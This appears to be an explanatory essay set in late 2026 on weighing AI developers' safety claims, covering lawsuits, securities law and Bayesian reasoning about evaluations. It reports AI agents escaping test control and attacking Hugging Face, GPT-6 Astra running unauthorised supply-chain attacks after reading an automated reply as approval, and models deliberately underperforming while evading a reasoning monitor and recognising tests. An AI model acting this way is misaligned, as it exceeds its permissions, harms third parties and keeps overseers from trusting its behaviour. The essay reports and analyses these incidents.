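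### California's case

California's own suit concerns claims much more like those developers make about dangerous models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims that OpenAI actually broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. It also claims that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

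The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, and does not seek penalties under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is older and broader than SB 53. The state had already told AI companies, in *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, that it covers "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" practices, old or new. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a false assurance concerned a catastrophe with more than 50 victims, or that OpenAI intended to deceive.

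Penalties charged per violation can also add up to large sums. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, 400 violations would bring a penalty of $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, and courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

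OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Neither point settles whether the company's earlier assurances were accurate. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

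During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which a system card might not have revealed. The state put the admission in its complaint. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each episode was.

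California has struggled to get more information from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced further questions about security incidents. The Attorney General's office complained that by November OpenAI had supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case proceeds, a judge can order the company to hand over relevant records, though some may stay sealed.

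### Promises to investors

Securities law puts far more money at stake. If Anthropic's registration statement contained a material error, or left out a material fact that investors needed, people who bought shares in the offering could sue under section 11 without proving that the company knew about it. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

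Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. If the discovery of a false statement in the filing pushed the shares 10% below the offering price, buyers could lose up to about $8 billion. They might recover less, because buyers who had sold earlier at a profit would have no claim, and Anthropic could argue that something else caused the fall.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, the Supreme Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) told courts to consider both its probability and its size. Even an unlikely catastrophe can therefore be material. For example, a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the value of a $1.2 trillion company is an expected loss of $6 billion.

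Opinions get more protection than statements of fact. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would expect to be told. A developer that wrote "we believe the risk is low" could be liable if it had run no tests, or if an outside evaluator had privately told it the risk was high.

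The puffery doctrine also protects companies here, because words like "safe" and "responsible" are hard to prove false. An exact claim such as "89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities" is easier to prove false, so it deserves somewhat more trust, provided that the developer also states the test conditions.

### Risks that have already happened

Companies can face penalties or lawsuits when they warn investors that something might happen after it already has. In 2015 Facebook learned that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. For more than two years it told investors only that someone might misuse such data. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019. Google discovered in 2018 that a fault had exposed private data on its social network, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Its parent company, Alphabet, later settled with shareholders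 for $350 million.

Federal appeal courts disagree about how far this principle goes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about Facebook without resolving the question. Still, a developer whose agents had already escaped from a test would take a legal risk if it told investors only that models "could" escape. The risk is smaller if newspapers have reported the incident, since investors can hardly claim that the company hid it. The principle matters most for incidents known only inside the company. OpenAI, which is preparing to list its shares, will have to decide how to describe the episodes behind its figure of 80.

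### "AI washing"

The SEC uses the term "AI washing" for false claims about a company's use of AI. Its first two cases, in March 2024, were against investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after claiming to feed clients' data into AI models it had never built. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after claiming, among other things, to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

In later cases the SEC pursued companies that were raising money or already listed. In June 2024 it charged Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly through false claims about the company's AI. In October 2024 Rimar Capital and two of its executives agreed to pay $310,000 for misdescribing an AI trading system. Presto Automation, which supplied voice-ordering systems to restaurants, settled in January 2025 without a fine. It had claimed to eliminate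 human order-taking, but most orders had needed human help.

The case involving the largest sum was that of Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged him in April 2025, alleging that workers overseas had made the purchases by hand.

These cases were comparatively easy because the claimed technology barely worked or didn't exist. A frontier developer has a working model, and its published score probably came from an actual test. To punish selective reporting, a regulator would have to show that the omitted runs or conditions made the published score misleading. No AI-washing case so far has depended on that question.

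### How much a penalty adds

As of early December 2026, no public record showed that a court or regulator had penalised a leading developer for misstating a model's dangers or test results. Penalties are a real possibility, but with so little precedent, a developer may reasonably expect a misleading statement to go unpunished.

Proving intent is particularly hard when the evidence is confidential. Investors who sue under rule 10b-5 normally cannot demand the company's internal documents until they have set out facts that create a strong inference of intent or recklessness. The best evidence may be an evaluator's unpublished report or a former employee's memory, both covered by confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so its launch posts and system cards may now expose it to such suits, but investors would face the same obstacle.

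Liability can also make companies say less. Shareholders can sue under rule 10b-5 over a half-truth, but the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that they cannot sue under it over pure silence. A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to delete a cautious paragraph about a worrying test rather than explain the test imperfectly. SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk in their transparency reports, but the reports can be short and vague.

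A penalty can deter true claims as well as false ones. To use invented figures, suppose that without a penalty, 90% of developers with adequate safeguards would call them adequate, and so would 60% of developers with inadequate ones. The claim would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If fear of a penalty cut the second figure to 30%, the ratio would rise to 3. But if it also made honest companies more guarded, cutting the first figure to 60%, the ratio would rise only to 2.

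The penalty would make silence weaker evidence of poor safeguards. Before the penalty, a developer with poor safeguards was four times as likely to stay silent as one with good safeguards (0.4 against 0.1). Afterwards, it would be 1.75 times as likely (0.7 against 0.4), because more of the silent developers would be following legal advice.

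## How to weigh an unpublished evaluation, with worked numbers

A developer's word is better evidence when the developer fears a penalty, but a reader still has to allow for sales motives, vetoes and missing results. One way to do this has five steps.

1. Split the claim into parts that different evidence could confirm or refute.
2. For each part, ask whether the speaker gains if people believe it.
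3. Ask who could have contradicted it, and whether they were free to do so in public.
4. Estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false.
5. Decide what to do, given the cost of each kind of mistake.

The answers to the questions about interest and freedom affect the estimates. The decision comes after the estimates and needs its own reasoning, because it can make sense to guard against a danger that probably isn't there.

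### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds.

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the first probability in step 4 divided by the second. A ratio of 1 leaves the claim as likely as before, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has a dangerous ability. Assume developers would make this announcement for 90% of models that have the ability and 30% of those that lack it. The announcement is then three times as likely if the model has the ability (0.9 / 0.3 = 3). A reader who had given the claim a 20% chance moves from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 43%.

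Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such models, 20 have the ability and 80 lack it. Developers make the announcement for 18 of the 20 that have it and 24 of the 80 that lack it, so 18 of the 42 announcements are true.

Now suppose the developer names one outside evaluator before testing starts. This evaluator reports support for the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, a ratio of 8. A supportive report raises the odds from 3:4 to 24:4, a probability of about 86%. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the evaluator ran its own test, so that its result didn't depend on what the developer had announced.

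### One favourable report out of five

Suppose instead that the developer secretly hires five independent evaluators of the same quality, and readers learn only that at least one supported the claim. If the claim is true, this happens 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2^5). If it is false, this still happens 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5), because each evaluator has a one in ten chance of wrongly supporting it. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.4, down from 8 with a single evaluator.

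| Evaluators secretly hired | Likelihood ratio of "at least one supported it" | Reader's probability, starting from 43% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 86% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 54% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 46% |

Publishing the best of many scores has the same effect. If the developer had to publish all five reports and only one supported the claim, that outcome would be about 51 times as probable if the claim were false as if it were true. The reader's probability that the claim is true would drop from 43% to 1.4%, even though the favourable report might be word for word the same in both cases.

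A developer's power to refuse publication does less harm when readers know who is testing. Suppose the developer names its single evaluator in advance and then blocks an unfavourable report. Readers notice that no report has appeared, which is 4.5 times as probable if the claim is false (0.9 / 0.2). Their odds that the claim is true fall from 3:4 (43%) to 1:6 (14%). They can still guess the direction of the result without seeing the details.

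If a developer hires an evaluator secretly, outsiders won't notice a missing report, and the developer can keep hiring evaluators until one supports its claim. Even a publicly named evaluator may fail to publish for innocent reasons, such as running out of time. If that happens in a quarter of cases regardless of the findings, a missing report is only about 2.3 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true.

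### Reports that share a source

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a test called Zero Energy, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. Readers could find the results in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. All three describe the same runs, and the journalists would have reported them whether or not AISI had made a mistake. If AISI's result had a ratio of 8, the second and third articles would therefore each have a ratio of about 1, and the total would stay at 8. Counting each article separately would wrongly give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512.

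Evaluators can also share some of their sources. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Suppose a second evaluator follows the first one's conclusion half the time and otherwise does its own work, reporting support with the same probabilities as before, 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Once the first has reported support, the second will do so with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.55 if it is false. Its report has a ratio of 1.6, so the two together have a ratio of about 13, compared with 64 for two fully independent reports.

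GPT-6 Astra got into the Zero Energy network in all 11 of the runs it finished, so we can say with 95% confidence that it would succeed there more than 76% of the time. But repeated runs of one test count as only one piece of evidence about other networks, since any peculiarity of the simulation affected every run.

### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level. A careful company might make such a weak claim about many borderline models. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

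A model can qualify in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. A model can meet either condition without the product on sale being dangerous, so the product's safety is a separate question.

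OpenAI had reasons both to avoid the rating and to want it. The rating obliged it to strengthen its safeguards, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the company warned customers that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. But the rating also advertised the model to security teams. Rediff reported it together with a perfect score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered.

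The best evidence for the first route comes from OpenAI's own experts, who had the model attack a browser and an operating system without guiding its research. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the normal protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. These results are impressive, but two described targets are weak evidence for the word "many".

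*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved none of the seven hardest, and its successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and thanked the company for its commitment to testing. Given that relationship, a finding that limits the client's claim is more believable than praise would be. The finding may also partly reflect a different definition of "hardened", or less time spent on each target.

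Zero Energy is relevant to the second route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network that was built without a planted way in and had its design checked by security reviewers. The models received only a goal. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

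The simulation had important gaps besides the missing security staff. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. According to Mathur, the researchers accept that they unintentionally started the models as if someone had already got them inside.

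This example uses invented probabilities to show one way to combine the evidence about the claim that GPT-6 Astra met at least one of the two conditions.

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | | | | 25% |
| OpenAI's rating and its own tests | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 50% |
| Irregular's results, with no success on fully hardened targets | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 33% |
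| AISI's unbroken success, with the router error | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 67% |

If AISI had set up the router correctly and seen the same results, one might lower 0.15 to 0.05, which would make the ratio 12 and the final figure 86%. This arithmetic isn't needed for the more modest claim that Astra is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, because OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all found this using different tests.

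OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model to date. This claim needs stronger support than the warning because it is a reassurance. OpenAI had built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which models could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI found Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other programs rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

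Both sets of results can be accurate. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra's higher figure may partly reflect greater ability. A model may also learn to avoid the mistake behind a famous incident without learning to respect limits elsewhere. Six days after launch, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. AISI says Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The most useful fact for a reader is that AISI could and did publish a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which also makes AISI's support for the hacking claim more credible.

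OpenAI's other evidence of better behaviour is a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags are weaker evidence if Astra is also harder to monitor, and there are signs that it is. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol in nearly every case and Astra in fewer than 11%.

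If a monitor catches 11% of bad acts, ten bad acts will all escape it 31% of the time (0.89^10). A clean record is then only about 3 times as likely from a model that never misbehaved as from one that misbehaved ten times. If the monitor caught half of bad acts, it would be about 1,000 times as likely. Astra had no instruction to hide anything in the 54,218 tasks, so the fall in flags may well reflect a real fall in bad acts. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, has described this kind of monitoring as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", Rediff reports.

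### The "low" risk of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September, as "low". Readers can largely take its word that the risk isn't negligible, because Anthropic gains little by admitting this and had raised its estimate for other new models from "very low" to "low" three weeks earlier. But the rating also means that the risk is no higher than "low", which Anthropic needs customers and regulators to believe.

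The word also doesn't specify how large the risk is. One reader may take it to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another a 1 in 10,000 chance, and no test result could show that both were wrong.

A low rating usually rests partly on the model's good behaviour in tests. Suppose a safe model would pass a series of tests 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that never recognised a test would pass 40% of the time. A pass would then have a ratio of 2.4. If the dangerous model recognised half the tests and behaved well in those, it might pass 70% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 1.4. After a pass, someone who started at even odds would then put the chance that the model is safe at 58% instead of 70%.

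A model could realistically recognize tests at that rate. OpenAI reports that in 52% of samples from Apollo Research's test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly, the model showed clear signs of knowing that its alignment was being tested. Anthropic has told investors that its models may also detect tests.

METR disputed part of Anthropic's August risk report, so its agreement that the models of mid-July posed a low risk is stronger evidence than the company's own statement. But METR drew on much of the same evidence, so a reader shouldn't multiply the weights of the two statements as if they were independent. METR's agreement also doesn't cover Opus 5.5, which came out two months after the models METR considered.

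AISI provides some evidence on the other side. During one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October, AISI published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, behaviour it called "possible, sustained, and new". Mythos 5 is a different model, and the attack, which AISI discovered and disclosed, was far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, the incident makes it harder to assume that Anthropic's tests would catch such behaviour in advance.

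The rating for Opus 5.5 is therefore plausible but only modestly supported. An argument that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe would be stronger, because it doesn't depend on how well the model behaves in a test. However, that argument weakens as models become more capable.

### Claude's 26% of the research

Also in September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. In the same period it found no sustained doubling of its research speed, the level at which its early warning threshold applies.

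Some investors hope that AI will build better AI, and other people fear it, so Anthropic might gain or lose by exaggerating the 26% figure. A model that rates its own developer's models could overstate their role, but the February figure limits how large that bias can have been. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the work that people led, it would have reported about 10% in February, but it reported under 1%. This reasoning fails if Anthropic changed its method between the two dates, or if the work became harder to judge as Claude did more of it. People could check the figure by rating a random sample themselves. With 400 pieces of work, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way.

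The definition of "leads" creates more doubt than the rater does. Claude might count as leading a project because it plans the steps and writes the code, even though a person chose the question and will judge the answer.

The 26% figure is consistent with the finding of no sustained doubling. If we treat it as a share of working time and generously assume that Claude's part now takes no time, the remaining work still takes 74% of the original time, so research goes 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude mostly leads short tasks that used to fill 10% of the time, research goes only 1.11 times as fast. The speedup is smaller still when people have to supervise the work and experiments have to wait for computers.

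The 26% figure doesn't rule out a doubling either. If Claude also helped people do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast, the total time would halve. Judging the speed-up requires direct evidence of speed, on which METR disagreed with Anthropic. METR's range for the speed-up by October, 1.3 to 3 times, includes both Anthropic's position and a clear breach of the threshold.

The finding of no doubling also deserves more suspicion than the 26%, because a doubling would have meant that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Suppose the company would report no doubling 95% of the time if there had been none, and 50% of the time if there had been one, since speed is hard to measure and the company makes the judgement itself. Its report would then be 1.9 times as likely if there had been no doubling as if there had been one, and METR's contrary view could easily cancel that evidence.

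### When to act on a doubtful warning

A reader doesn't have to believe a warning before acting on it. Suppose a company hears that criminals will soon be able to use models like Astra, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will suffer an attack as a result. It can spend $50,000 on faster repairs and better monitoring, which would cut the damage from an attack from $1 million to $200,000. This reduces its expected loss by $80,000 (10% of $800,000), which is more than the $50,000 it would spend.

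| Choice | Loss if the attack comes | Loss if it doesn't | Average loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | $250,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Do nothing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The precaution is the better choice even though the attack will probably never come. It costs $50,000 whether or not there is an attack and saves $800,000 if there is one, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 50,000 / 800,000, or 6.25%. A drastic measure that cost $300,000 and prevented the same damage would be worth taking only if that chance exceeded 37.5%.

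Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reasoned in much the same way about Zero Energy. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But he urged organisations to repair flaws within hours, take unnecessary systems off the internet and replace those they can't monitor. These measures also help against ordinary criminals, so they would still be useful if the warning about AI proved wrong.

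OpenAI's safeguards give such organisations some time, but perhaps not much. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

Developers also separate deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. OpenAI began restricting work on Astra in August, when it could say only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

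### Invented probabilities and missed alarms

The probabilities in these examples are invented, so the final percentages deserve no more confidence than the guesses behind them. A reader can test how much a guess matters by changing it. If developers would make the announcement in the first example about 20% to 60% of harmless models, its ratio lies between 1.5 and 4.5, and someone who started at 20% would end between 27% and 53%. If every figure in that range leads to the same decision, the uncertainty doesn't matter. Otherwise, the reader knows to look for evidence of how often developers make such announcements about harmless models.

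Some conclusions also hold for nearly any numbers. A favourable report that a developer picked from several is weaker evidence than one from an evaluator it named in advance, and a report that only copies another adds no evidence. People who refuse to use numbers still make these judgements when they call a claim "fairly convincing", but double-counting a source is then harder for others to spot.

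Over time, a reader can replace guesses with a record of how many of a developer's checkable claims held up. Anthropic's claim to have found real software flaws held up well when outsiders checked it, while OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath was much higher than the released model could achieve. A handful of cases are too few to set a percentage, but they are a better start than general trust or distrust.

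A more serious objection is that people who get used to discounting company warnings will ignore a true one. That would happen if they treated every warning as worthless, but the method only reduces the weight they give to some warnings. A warning from a developer with something to sell may have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 3 for the same warning from a disinterested source. Both ratios are above 1, so both warnings should increase a reader's concern.

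Even the weaker warning can change a decision. Suppose the company with the $50,000 precaution had put the chance of an attack at 5%, just below its break-even point of 6.25%. A warning with a ratio of 1.5 raises the chance to 7.3%, so the company should take the precaution. If it habitually ignored developers' warnings, it would keep its estimate at 5% and not take the precaution.

Earlier false alarms are a reason to lower the ratio for the next warning from the same source, but a much weaker reason to lower the starting probability, because the next warning concerns a different and usually more capable model. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm, but that is almost no evidence about whether a model that can break into a company network for $429 will cause harm.
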